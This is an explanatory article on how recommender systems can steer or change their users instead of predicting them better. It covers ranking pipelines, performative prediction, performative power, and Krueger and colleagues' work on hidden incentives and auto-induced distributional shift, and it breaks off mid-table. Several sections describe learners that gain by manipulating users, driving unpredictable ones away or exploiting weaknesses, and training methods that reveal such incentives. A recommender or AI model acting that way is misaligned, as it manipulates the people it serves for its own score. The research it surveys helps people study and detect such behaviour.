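# How recommender systems can learn to change their users, and how that differs from predicting them better

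## How a recommender is trained and where the user enters

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a service sees, such as posts in a social feed, videos in an app or products in a shop. Companies train these systems on engagement, meaning recorded reactions such as clicks, likes and watch time, and also judge them by it. A system's score can rise because its model fits users better, or because the users have changed and become easier to predict or more inclined to react. Most of the foundational research on this second possibility dates from 2015 to 2024, and much of it relies on simulated users.

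Suppose a video app's owners score it on clicks, and a viewer clicks on half of the football clips it offers her. With no other information, a model can predict her response to the next clip no better than a coin toss. The engineers then add the time of day to the model's inputs and find that she clicks on nine clips in ten in the evening and one in ten in the morning. The model now predicts her response correctly for nine clips in ten, and if the app shows football only in the evening, she clicks on nine-tenths of the football it shows, though her tastes haven't changed. The app could have reached the same figures without the time of day by showing her football at all hours until she became a keen follower and clicked on nine clips in ten whenever they appeared. A model that always predicted a click would then also be right nine times in ten. Accuracy and click rate are 90 per cent in both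 cases, so the owners can't tell from these figures whether the model improved or the viewer changed.

### The path of one recommendation

When the viewer opens the app, the service has to pick a short list from what may be millions of items. It cannot examine them all closely, so a first stage, called retrieval or candidate generation, uses little compute to narrow them down. Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, a public outline of Facebook's Video tab, describes a lightweight model that selects about 1,000 videos at this stage. Meta's outline for short videos, *Facebook Reels AI system*, gives the number as 10 to 100.

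A heavier model then estimates how likely this viewer is to react to each candidate, and in what way. X (2026), in the documentation for the published code of its For You feed, lists fifteen such reactions. They include a like, a reply, a repost and a pause over the post, but also blocking the author and reporting the post. The score of a post is a weighted sum of the estimates:

score = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(actionᵢ)

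Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks and reports carry negative ones. The sizes of the weights matter a good deal, but the first release of the code, in January 2026, left them out. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), a trade-press review, found no training data in it either. For illustration, the philosopher Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, with deductions for clickbait and fake accounts. Ignoring watch time, a clip with a 10 per cent chance of a like, 2 per cent of a comment and 1 per cent of a share scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.26. It ranks above a clip with a 20 per cent chance of a like, 1 per cent of a comment and no chance of a share, which scores 0.23.

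X's code then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, and removes any that are deleted or violent. The viewer sees the resulting list and may or may not react to it.

Her reaction is raw material for the next model. Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking*, describe the practice at LinkedIn, where each display of a post becomes a training example and its labels record what the member did: lingered past a set time, liked, commented, shared. Fresh records update the model every day. For a display with outcome y, equal to 1 if the member acted and 0 if she did not, and a predicted probability p, training lowers the loss

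−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

which is close to zero when a confident prediction came true and large when it failed.

The user enters this loop at two points. The first is in the loss, where y records what she did and the training procedure treats it as a fact to fit. The second is when the system shows her something, which may change how she responds later. After a month of football clips, for example, she may produce a different y. The formula does not represent this effect, even though y depends on both the user and the policy, which is the rule the system uses to pick what to show next given what it has recorded.

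A log can also change while the person stays the same. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that alter what they predict, describes several feedback loops, two of which apply to recommenders. In one, the decision limits which data are collected. A lender who approves only the applicants a model scores highly will later have repayment records only for them. In the other, which the review calls an individual feedback loop, the decision changes the person, and retraining then picks up the changed characteristics. If the video app stops offering cookery, its log will show no clicks on cookery whether or not the viewer has lost interest in it.

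### What platforms run in 2026

In the papers and code that platforms published in 2026, the stages mostly keep this order, but the model represents a person differently. X reports that it has removed every hand-engineered feature, and that a transformer, the neural-network design behind chatbots, now works from the sequence of posts a user liked, answered and shared. LinkedIn's new ranker, which serves most of the feed traffic on a network of 1.2 billion members, uses up to 1,000 of the posts most recently shown to a member, each paired with how she responded. It uses about 80 per cent fewer features than its predecessor, but keeps some, including a post's popularity with other people, which still improved the predictions markedly. Such models represent a user almost entirely by her reactions to items that earlier versions of the system selected, so their input also reflects any effect those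 versions had on her habits.

Retrieval is changing too. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that on Kwai's short-video service in Brazil, 57 per cent of everything users see comes from a generative model, which produces video identifiers much as a language model produces words. Separate ranking and re-ranking stages follow. *UNIQUE* (2026) presents a single system that Baidu designed for both retrieval and ranking. In Baidu's main app, however, the system has so far run in the retrieval stage, where it has handled every request in three feeds since January 2026.

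Meta has begun to ask users about their interests as well as record their clicks. Its paper *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a one-question survey that asks randomly chosen viewers how well a video matched their interests. A small model learns to predict the answers, and its predictions are added to the inputs of the ranking score. On Instagram and Facebook, users can also see some of the interests that the system has inferred about them, remove the wrong ones and add their own. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the day Instagram users declared new interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6 per cent of them. Stated interests therefore also affect the behavioural data, because users' clicks and watch time on those videos go into the ordinary training data.

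### Testing a new version

Engineers test a new model on old logs before they deploy it to users. In this offline evaluation, they hold back some of the recorded reactions, have the model predict them, and score the predictions. A common score is AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen display that drew a click above a randomly chosen one that did not. The method is easy to run but can mislead. At LinkedIn, long looks at posts cluster within a visit, so in training the model could use a member's earlier reactions from the same visit, which it would not have when ranking the page live. Hertel and colleagues shuffled the posts within each visit to remove this advantage.

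Shuffling does nothing about a deeper difficulty, which is that a log holds reactions only to what the old policy showed. In the notation that Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, uses, a logging policy μ produced the data and a target policy π is the one under study. If μ chose items partly at random, with known probabilities, analysts can reweight the log to estimate the value of π:

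V(π) ≈ (1/n) Σ [ π(a|h) / μ(a|h) ] × r

Here h is the user's recorded history, a is the item shown, r is the reaction and n is the number of displays. If the old policy showed a clip one time in ten and the new one would show it five times in ten, each recorded reaction to it counts five times. A clip that the old policy never showed has no recorded reactions to reweight. The logged reactions also come from people already influenced by the old policy. To estimate how they would react after a month under the new one, analysts would need weights for whole sequences of recommendations, and these weights soon become too erratic to be of much use.

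An A/B test gets round this by assigning users at random to two versions of a system, so that any difference in results beyond noise is an effect of the version. LinkedIn's new ranker raised time spent by 2.10 per cent and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52 per cent compared with the old one. In a seven-day test, Kwai gave its new retrieval model to 7.32 per cent of devices and found that usage time per device rose by 0.37 per cent. But if a new version raises viewing partly by fitting people better and partly by changing them, the test measures only their combined effect. A change in users that takes months will also hardly show up in a week-long test.

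The problem also arises in longer tests. Tencent's engineers tried a retrieval channel called BARGE on 6 per cent of live traffic for two weeks, then rolled it out to everyone except a long-term holdback group. *TGR* (2026) reports that the long-term gains were larger and steadier than the test had indicated, and attributes this partly to retraining on reactions to BARGE's selections, which helped the system model those items better. That is plausible, but engagement would also have risen if users had got used to BARGE's selections and come to like them. Comparing their engagement with the holdback group's is not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

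### One reaction or many

A policy is myopic if it optimises only the immediate reaction to the current recommendation. It is long-horizon if it optimises the sum of reactions over many future recommendations, usually with a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reactions count for less:

- myopic: maximise E[ r₀ ]
- long-horizon: maximise E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Suppose a viewer has a 50 per cent chance of clicking on clip A, which doesn't change her, so she has the same chance of clicking on each of the next nine clips. She has only a 30 per cent chance of clicking on clip B, but it introduces her to a subject, and afterwards she clicks 60 per cent of the time. With γ close to 1, showing A first yields about 5.0 expected clicks over ten recommendations, and showing B first yields about 0.3 + 9 × 0.6 = 5.7. The myopic policy therefore shows A, while the long-horizon policy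 shows B, whose advantage comes entirely from the change in the viewer. The expected clicks are the same whether she is glad of the new subject or comes to regret it. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that train a policy on rewards received over time, can find choices like B by trial and error.

The rankers at X and LinkedIn score a post on predicted reactions to that post, which is myopic in form, but the firms that run such rankers look further ahead. Kwai's engineers, for example, also counted how many users were still coming back after seven days. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta included return visits in the scores of individual videos. Researchers there asked users how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen, trained a model to predict the answer, and raised videos with a predicted probability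 above 0.76 while lowering those below 0.38. Over a fourteen-day A/B test, sessions per user rose slightly and complaints fell. The paper models next-day return and does not claim that two weeks of data establish any longer-run value to users.

### What a click reveals

Behaviour is what a person does, a preference is what she wants or values, and a belief is what she takes to be true. A log of reactions contains only behaviour. The viewer who now clicks on football at all hours may have come to love the game. That would be a preference shift, a change in what she wants rather than in what the system has recorded about it. Or she may have come to believe, rightly or wrongly, that her colleagues talk of little else. In that case she still wants company at lunch, and only her view of how to get it has changed. She may also have simply fallen into a habit.

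A single reaction can mean several things. Brown considers a user who skips one video and stays on the next for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it and want more, found it eye-catching but a waste of time, watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because his spouse was talking to him. Brown's larger point draws on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires, the things we spontaneously want, and second-order desires, the wants we endorse on reflection. A user can want the next clip and still wish he didn't. Some evidence that this is common comes from an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, in which 78 per cent of participants set themselves binding limits on screen time and kept them to the final weeks.

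Platforms have measured the gap themselves. Meta checked its earlier rules for inferring interests against survey answers and found that only 48.3 per cent of the videos the rules marked as matching a viewer's interests did so by the viewer's own account. The model it trained on survey answers reached a precision of 63.2 per cent. In a study by Guo and colleagues, users rated about 88.5 per cent of the interests displayed to them as accurate, though the system had already filtered out poorly supported ones. Of the interests that users rejected, 41 per cent reflected things they had viewed without personal interest. Engagement signals can also conflict. Instagram users liked recommendations that matched their declared interests more often than other recommendations (11.55 against 9.90 per cent) but spent 10 per cent less time on them, so whether such videos count as a success depends on the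 weights in the scoring formula. Engagement therefore gives information about what people want, but a system can increase it without serving them any better.

Influencing people's choices is not inherently sinister, and the terms "nudge" and "manipulation" help distinguish the cases. The 2008 book *Nudge*, by the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, defines a nudge as a change in how options are presented that predictably shifts choices while leaving every option open. A feed that puts a documentary first and keeps everything else a swipe away is a nudge. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what counts. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, whose account Brown discusses, define it as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities to steer her towards the manipulator's ends. An app that timed its advertisements for when a teenager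 felt worthless would fit that definition, even if it left every other option on the screen.

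## Better predictions or more predictable people

Standard machine learning theory cannot express the difference between finding out when a viewer likes football and turning her into someone who always does, because it assumes that a model does not affect the people whose data it fits. The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem in 1928, when he argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy it described. Researchers now call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is about. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), describes how content recommendations can be self-fulfilling. A model predicts that a visitor will like a video, so the platform displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. Traffic forecasts can defeat themselves,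 because drivers move to the road that an app reports as clear.

### Learning and steering

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, an earlier paper with the same title, brought the idea into machine learning by means of a distribution map. Let θ stand for the parameters of a model, the numbers that training adjusts. The map assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ), which describes who the users are and how they react once the company has deployed that model. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data from a distribution D. Its performative risk is its average error on the data that its own deployment brings about:

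PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

The model appears twice in this expression, once as the thing that makes errors and once as a cause of the data. To separate the two roles, let φ be the model now running, so that D(φ) describes the present users. Adding and subtracting the new model's error on those users gives

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [ Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ)) ]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first term "learning", because it means fitting people as they are. The bracket is the change in the model's error that comes from the change in the data, and making it negative is "steering". They point out that the identity is a tautology. It holds whatever the users are like and implies nothing about anyone's intentions.

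If a user clicks with probability p and the model predicts q, the expected squared error is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is the uncertainty about whether the user will click, and the second comes from the model's error in estimating p. Suppose half of an app's users click on a football clip with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The current model predicts 0.5 for everyone, which gives an expected error of 0.25. A better model tells the two groups apart, which lowers the error to 0.16 without changing anyone's behavior. A third model predicts 0.9 for everyone, and the app then pushes football until everyone does click with probability 0.9, which lowers the error to 0.09.

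| Model | Error on present users | Steering term | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 by group | 0.16 | 0 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 for everyone | 0.41 | −0.32 | 0.09 |

The third model is the worst of the three on the old data, so engineers who compared them on logs would reject it. It becomes the best only after people have changed to suit it.

Shmueli and Tafti (2020), in *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification*, make the same point using the textbook division of prediction error into bias, variance and noise. Bias is error from a model of the wrong form, variance is error from having too little data, and noise is the error that remains even with the right model and unlimited data. Learning reduces bias and variance, whereas changing the users' behaviour reduces noise. In the example, telling the groups apart removes a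 squared bias of 0.09 but leaves noise of 0.16, which fitting cannot reduce while the inputs stay the same.

An error below the noise level doesn't prove that users have changed, because the noise level depends on what data the model has. Adding an input can lower it, as the time of day did for the viewer who liked football only in the evening. Engineers seldom know which other inputs would lower it, so they seldom know how low the error could go without any change in the users.

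Steering can be subtler than in the third row. Suppose the model predicts 0.8 and 0.2, and the app's selections then push the two groups to 0.9 and 0.1. The error falls from 0.16 on the old data to 0.10 after deployment, so the steering term is −0.06. The model had learned a real difference between the groups, and the app then widened it. The term can also be positive. If the viewers with a prediction of 0.8 see so much football that they tire of it and click only half the time, the error on them rises from 0.16 to 0.34.

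Shmueli and Tafti focus mainly on platforms that sell predictions to other firms. They imagine a company that buys mental-health risk scores for a stress-reduction app. The platform could make its scores more accurate by making the people it had scored as high-risk actually become high-risk, which is the opposite of what the customer wanted. The customer might also find the predictions less accurate in use, once the platform was no longer influencing people to match them. The paper analyzes what a platform could do and offers no new evidence that any platform does it.

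### Users who leave and users who react differently

The data can change because the app has different users or because the same users behave differently. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) define auto-induced distributional shift as any change in a system's input data caused by the system's own outputs. They distinguish the two cases with older statistical terms. Let x be what the system has recorded about a user and y her reaction. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of users. For example, a news outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the way a user with a given record reacts. For example, exposure to a false story can make people more inclined to believe it, and so presumably more interested in similar stories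 later.

A recommender can improve its score as much by driving people away as by persuading them. Suppose half of the users click with probability 0.5 and half with probability 0.9, and the model predicts both correctly. Its mean error is (0.25 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.17. If the first half leaves, the error falls to 0.09, the same as when everyone became a football follower, though nobody who stayed has changed. The average click rate also rises, from 0.7 to 0.9. The loss is visible only in the total number of clicks. If each user saw one clip, the original hundred would have clicked about 70 times, while the remaining fifty click about 45 times.

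Which of the two terms applies depends on what the system records. If the app has no input that distinguishes the groups, the departure of the first half looks like concept shift, because the probability that "a user" clicks rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The opposite confusion is likely in the rankers that X and LinkedIn described in 2026, because their main input is the user's history of reactions. When a viewer comes to love football, her history fills with football, and the model may predict her correctly by the same rule it already applied to other fans. P(y|x) is then unchanged, and only the mix of histories differs. A log can therefore contain concept shift without a preference shift, or a preference shift without concept shift.

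Auto-induced distributional shift isn't bad in itself. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a system that warns drivers of imminent collisions. If it works, drivers brake, the predicted crashes don't happen, and the data change as the designers intended. They object to the news example because the designers wanted to predict existing readers' interests better, but the system changed who the readers were or what interested them. Even if a system could make its predictions more accurate this way, training may not lead it to do so.

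### Models that confirm themselves

In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon answered Morgenstern's pessimism mathematically. If an outcome between 0 and 1 is a continuous function R of the published prediction ŷ, then at least one prediction satisfies ŷ = R(ŷ) and so comes true after publication. (The graph of R is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the outcome equals the prediction.) Suppose football fans click on a clip with probability 0.6 + 0.2q when a model predicts q, because a higher prediction moves the clip to a better place on the screen. A prediction of 0.75 then comes true.

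Perdomo and colleagues extended this reasoning to models that make a different prediction for each person. They call a model performatively stable if no other model has a lower error on the data that results from deploying it. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's error on the data that results from its own deployment. When predictions affect nobody, both are the ordinary best-fitting model. Otherwise they can be different models, as Perdomo and colleagues show with the example of a biased coin.

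The coin example also applies to the video app. Suppose x is +1 for football fans and −1 for everyone else, and the two groups are the same size. The model predicts a click with probability ½ + θx, and the actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx. μ measures how far the groups differ when the model predicts 0.5 for everyone, and ε measures how strongly predictions influence clicks. Training on data collected before predictions influenced clicks gives θ = μ. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). The errors are the same for both groups because their probabilities are mirror images. With μ and ε both 0.2, the results for the fans are as follows.

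| Model | Predicted click rate | Actual click rate | Error after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on uninfluenced users | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.183 |

The optimal model exaggerates, predicting 0.833 for people who then click with probability 0.767. The exaggeration pushes both groups towards more one-sided behaviour, which reduces the error by more than the exaggeration adds. An engineer who refitted the model to its own data would change the prediction to 0.767 and expect the error to fall to 0.179. After deployment, the error would instead be 0.186, higher than before the refit, because the new prediction would influence people less.

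The stable model gives no such cause for correction, because its predictions match what people do and refitting it on fresh data returns the same model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, in which "what we hear doesn't challenge our beliefs". Yet the stable model has changed its users, who would have clicked at rates of 0.7 and 0.3 and now click at 0.75 and 0.25. Its data can't show this change, because they include no users who were exposed to a different model. A recommender may therefore be perfectly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies, and still have changed people a lot.

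Companies can arrive at such a point simply by retraining. In the framework, each round picks the model with the lowest error on the data from the last deployment:

θₖ₊₁ = the θ that minimises Risk(θ, D(θₖ))

If the first model predicts 0.5 for everyone, the next predictions for the fans are 0.7, 0.74 and 0.748, and they settle at 0.75. Each round leaves a fifth of the remaining distance. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles in this way if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most that the data can move for each unit of change in the parameters. They measure this movement with the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the records must shift to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ measures how sharply the error curves upward as the parameters move away from their best values, and β measures how much the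 slope of the error can change when the data change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If users react too strongly, each new model can disturb the data more than the last one did, and retraining may never settle.

The proof requires a loss with a single, well-curved minimum in the parameters, which the neural networks in current recommenders do not have. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe later work that can avoid this requirement by measuring sensitivity in the predictions instead of the parameters. A more serious limitation for modeling preferences is that D(θ) depends only on the deployed model, so the same model always produces the same data, whatever came before it. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) replaces D(θ) with a map that depends on both the model and the population's present state, so the effects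 of past recommendations on users can persist.

Retraining is less likely to settle when users' past behavior affects what they do next. In the paper's numerical example, the outcome, which could represent a user's daily viewing, becomes 1 + εd + εθ, where d is its previous value and θ is the prediction. With ε = 0.6, each retraining step is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so the process diverges. Without the term for the past, each step would be 0.6 times as large as the last, and the process would converge. For squared error, including that term tightens the condition for convergence in this example from ε < 1 to ε < ½. A taste that reinforces itself can therefore keep changing under a retraining schedule that would let it settle if users started afresh each day.

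### What limits the gain from steering

A small service whose users barely respond to its choices can't gain much by steering. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turned this into a measure. Let z(u) be the data of user u as things stand, and z_f(u) the data she would produce if the firm took action f, such as deploying a particular new ranking model. Performative power is the largest average change that any available action could cause:

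P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σᵤ E[ dist(z(u), z_f(u)) ]

U is the set of users, |U| is the number of users, and "sup" is the largest value the average can reach or approach. The investigator chooses which data to include and how to measure distance. To study influence on the viewing of radical videos, z(u) could be the time a user spends watching them, and the distance could be the difference in minutes. Measuring P takes an experiment or a good substitute for one, because the definition requires a comparison with what users would otherwise have done. It doesn't require knowing what the firm is trying to achieve.

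The bound concerns two models. One, θ_SL, comes from ordinary supervised learning on existing data. The other, θ_PO, is performatively optimal and takes full advantage of the users' reactions. Then

PR(θ_SL) ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 4LP

where L is the most that the loss can change when a record moves by one unit of distance. The proof is short. Every model the firm could deploy leaves the data within P of where they are now, so the data under any two models are at most 2P apart, and moving from one to the other changes a given model's error by at most 2LP. The argument needs two such moves. One takes the supervised model from the old data to the data it brings about. The other takes the optimal model back to the old data, where it can do no better than the supervised model, which has the lowest error there by construction.

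So a firm with no performative power gains nothing from steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a price taker in economics, a seller too small to affect the market price. The bound is much less informative about a powerful firm. In the football example, raising everyone's click probability to 0.9 changes it by 0.1 in one group and 0.7 in the other, an average of 0.4. If that is the most the app can do, and if everyone who would have clicked before still does, P is 0.4 and L is 1. The bound on the gain is then 1.6, although squared error here can't exceed 1 and the actual gain over the model that tells the groups apart is 0.07. If P were 0.01, the bound would be 0.04, a quarter of that model's error. High performative power means that a firm could change its users' behavior a good deal, but doing so may not benefit the firm. Hardt and colleagues add that having this power is not the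 same as causing harm, which has to be argued separately.

They also examined how competition affects P, in a simplified market where people alter their own features to get a favourable decision from a firm's model. A monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Two firms that offer perfect substitutes have none. With many firms, each with little power, the market approaches a performatively stable point, but if the firms colluded, they could steer to the optimum as a monopolist would. Social feeds are far from perfect substitutes, since a user who leaves one loses her contacts there and the history that made its recommendations fit. Even if competition stops firms from profiting by steering, the example of retraining shows that users can still change, because a stable point can be some distance from where they began.

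### Clicks in place of errors

Platforms care about prediction error mostly as a means to engagement, and the distinction carries over. Hardt and colleagues note that it applies to any objective. Let Eng(θ, D) be the average number of clicks that a system θ obtains from users with distribution D. Then

Eng(θ, D(θ)) = Eng(θ, D(φ)) + [ Eng(θ, D(θ)) − Eng(θ, D(φ)) ]

and now larger values are better. Suppose that half the users click on football with probability 0.8 and on cookery with probability 0.2, while the other half have the opposite tastes. Showing football to everyone yields 0.5 clicks per display. Showing each group its favourite yields 0.8, a gain that comes wholly from learning. If the app persists with football until everyone clicks on it with probability 0.9, the system scores 0.5 on the users as they were and a further 0.4 from steering. It ends ahead of the system that gave people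 what they already wanted.

Optimizing for engagement also gives a platform a reason to steer users toward more clicks, which optimizing for accuracy alone does not. If an app has bored its users until each has a 0.1 probability of clicking, a model that predicts 0.1 for everyone has an error of 0.09. A model that predicts 0.9 for everyone has the same error in an app whose enthusiastic users click with that probability. Consistent behavior lowers prediction error even when users are consistently uninterested, but a firm that depends on clicks has reason to prefer enthusiastic users. Hardt and colleagues suggest ways a platform might make users both more predictable and more engaged. It could reward video makers for consistency, which makes their audiences easier to predict, or recommend addictive material to viewers with a weakness for it.

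Their paper also connects the two terms to how engineers choose between systems. Training on historical data optimises the learning term. Choosing by A/B test optimises the sum of the two terms, so it can favour a version that steers users even if engineers trained every version purely to fit old logs.

### From a test group to everyone else

Experiments are one way to find D(θ), but old data are sometimes enough. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov, 2025) studies yes-or-no predictions that change the chance of the outcome linearly. For example, a patient's chance of getting worse might rise from p to (1 − s)p + s after a pessimistic prognosis, where s is the strength of the effect, and stay at p after an optimistic one. If s is known, a developer can use data collected before deployment to make an estimate of a model's error after deployment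 that is right on average. Any class of models that is learnable in the ordinary sense, meaning that enough data reliably lead to a nearly best model in the class, then remains learnable. If predictions can change outcomes in any way at all, learning from the old data is impossible.

A developer who knows how users react to predictions can also easily plan to steer them. Suppose that users click on a clip with probability 0.2, and that predicting a click puts the clip at the top of their screen. Predicting "no click" is wrong 20 per cent of the time. By the same formula as before, predicting "click" is wrong with probability 0.8 × (1 − s), which is less than 20 per cent once the strength s exceeds 0.75. Above that value, minimising the estimated error means predicting "click", which makes these users likely to click, and the developer can work this out without exposing anyone to the new model.

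Nobody running a recommender knows the value of s in advance. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe estimating the reaction from past deployments by treating each earlier prediction as an extra input alongside the user's features. This can work if the old system partly randomised its predictions, or if its predictions took only a few distinct values. If every prediction was a continuous, fixed function of the features, the guarantees fail. Two users with the same features then always received the same prediction, so the log contains no direct comparison of how such users react to different predictions.

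The remaining difficulty is that companies observe how a sample of people reacts to a model's predictions, then deploy the model to everyone. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) proves limits on how much the model's error can grow from the sample to the population when either or both react. The proofs make few assumptions about the reaction beyond a cap on how abruptly it can change. In the worst case, which the paper calls an empirical echo chamber, people in the sample fulfil the predictions and the wider population does the opposite. In the paper's example, a routing app's test drivers in San Francisco trust its forecasts and make them come true, while drivers in the rest of the Bay Area defy them.

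In the football example, suppose the test users change until they click with probability 0.9, as the model predicts, giving an error of 0.09. If everyone else stays the same, with half clicking with probability 0.8 and half with probability 0.2, the same model's error on them is 0.41. If they instead react against the clips and click with probability 0.1, the error is 0.73.

Rodemann and colleagues illustrate their bounds on German employment records. Among 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816, or about 3 per cent, had at least one changed feature in their records fourteen days later. Rodemann and colleagues treat these changes as reactions to predictions. Under their bound, the model's error on the general population could then exceed its error on the sample by up to 0.3, with 95 per cent confidence. The error is measured in logarithmic loss, where always predicting 0.5 gives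 a loss of about 0.69. Ordinary sampling uncertainty accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.3, and the changed records account for the other 0.29. The bound relies on very general assumptions and the real gap could be far smaller, but it indicates how quickly guarantees weaken when even a few people in the data have responded to the model.

The bounds loosen further with each retraining on the altered sample, and they loosen exponentially when people react strongly. The first model therefore has the best guarantee, because it was fitted before anyone had reacted. The altered samples are still useful, because the number of people who change in each round helps to estimate what share of the wider population will react, though not in which direction they will move.

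## How a training procedure can start to change users unasked

A company may be able to profit by steering its users and still train a recommender that never does so. In a 2020 paper, Krueger and colleagues studied when training leads a system to steer users for gain, though nobody intended it. In experiments without real users, they found that the training procedure can determine whether this happens, even when the model, the task and the measure of success stay the same.

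### Incentives that training reaches or misses

In their terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance, and absent otherwise. An incentive to drive away the less predictable half of users is present in the app, because its prediction error falls from 0.17 to 0.09 when they leave. If both halves were equally predictable, that incentive would be absent.

A present incentive is revealed to a learner (the system in training) if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would come to perform the behaviour it rewards more often than chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden. If engineers fit a ranker to last month's log, its incentive to drive people away is hidden, because a user who leaves next month can't change the errors on displays already in the log. The incentive could be revealed if the company ran several rankers on separate groups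 of users for a month and kept the one with the lowest error. A ranker that had bored the unpredictable half of its users into leaving would then have a good chance of being kept.

A learner pursues an incentive if it performs the rewarded behaviour, and eschews it if it doesn't. Even when training reveals an incentive to drive users away, a ranker might drive nobody away because it is too hard to learn which clips would do so, because changing people's interests increases its reward more, or by luck. Good behaviour in a complicated system is therefore weak evidence that an incentive is hidden. So Krueger and colleagues built two very simple environments in which a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its training revealed. They call these unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

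Hiding a ranker's incentive to change its users does not prevent it from changing them by accident, and it gives the ranker no incentive to keep them as they are. Krueger and colleagues often prefer this to an incentive to preserve people's preferences, since a system with that incentive might stop people from changing their minds after hearing a good argument. They worry more that engineers hide incentives without knowing it, for example by training only on old logs, and may then reveal them with a change that looks harmless.

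### A prediction task with a second way to gain

In the first unit test, which is supervised, the learner only has to predict two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at each step, without any input. The environment draws y₂ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It draws y₁ from a distribution with mean 0 and a variance of σ² in one state of the environment and 0 in the other. The best prediction for the present step is 0 for both numbers. However, if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the environment will be in the state where y₁ is always 0 at the next step.

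If a number has mean 0 and variance v, predicting q gives an expected squared error of v + q². Predicting just above 0.5 for y₂ therefore adds slightly more than 0.25 to the present error and removes σ² from the next one. Always predicting 0 for both numbers gives a total error of 1 + σ² per step, while always predicting just over 0.5 for y₂ gives about 1.25, so the second strategy has the lower long-run error whenever σ² exceeds 0.25. A recommender would be doing something similar if it showed a viewer clips because they would make her reactions easier to predict tomorrow, even though it could predict her reactions to those clips less well today.

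Stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, moves each prediction in the direction that lowers the error just measured. A single draw of y₂ can move its prediction up or down, but on average the draws move it towards 0. The calculation leaves out the effect on the next step. Learners trained this way passed the test.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a method that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a form of meta-learning, in which an outer loop adjusts how an inner loop learns. Here the inner loop is ordinary training, which several learners undergo in parallel. After every interval of T training steps, the outer loop does three things:

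1. It measures the performance of each learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent.
3. It randomly alters every learner's hyperparameters, the settings, such as the size of each training step, that engineers otherwise choose by hand.

Many meta-learning methods adjust only the hyperparameters. Population-based training also copies the learned parameters, so if one learner drifts to a prediction above 0.5 and does well, the outer loop can spread that prediction to others before the inner loop corrects it. With large populations, learners often failed the test. The measure of performance was still prediction error, and the outer loop used only the error on the last step of each interval.

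Engineers still use population-based training, including the copying step that caused the failures in the unit test. *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) describes the method as particularly effective in reinforcement learning, where the data keep shifting as the learners change. It also notes that the copying step replaces unlucky learners with luckier ones. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a version to eight language models at once, and population-level decisions during training improved the results in its experiments. Neither paper is about recommenders.

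### A game against one's own past

The second unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Here a single learner plays each round against its own previous action. Its rewards are as follows.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
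| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

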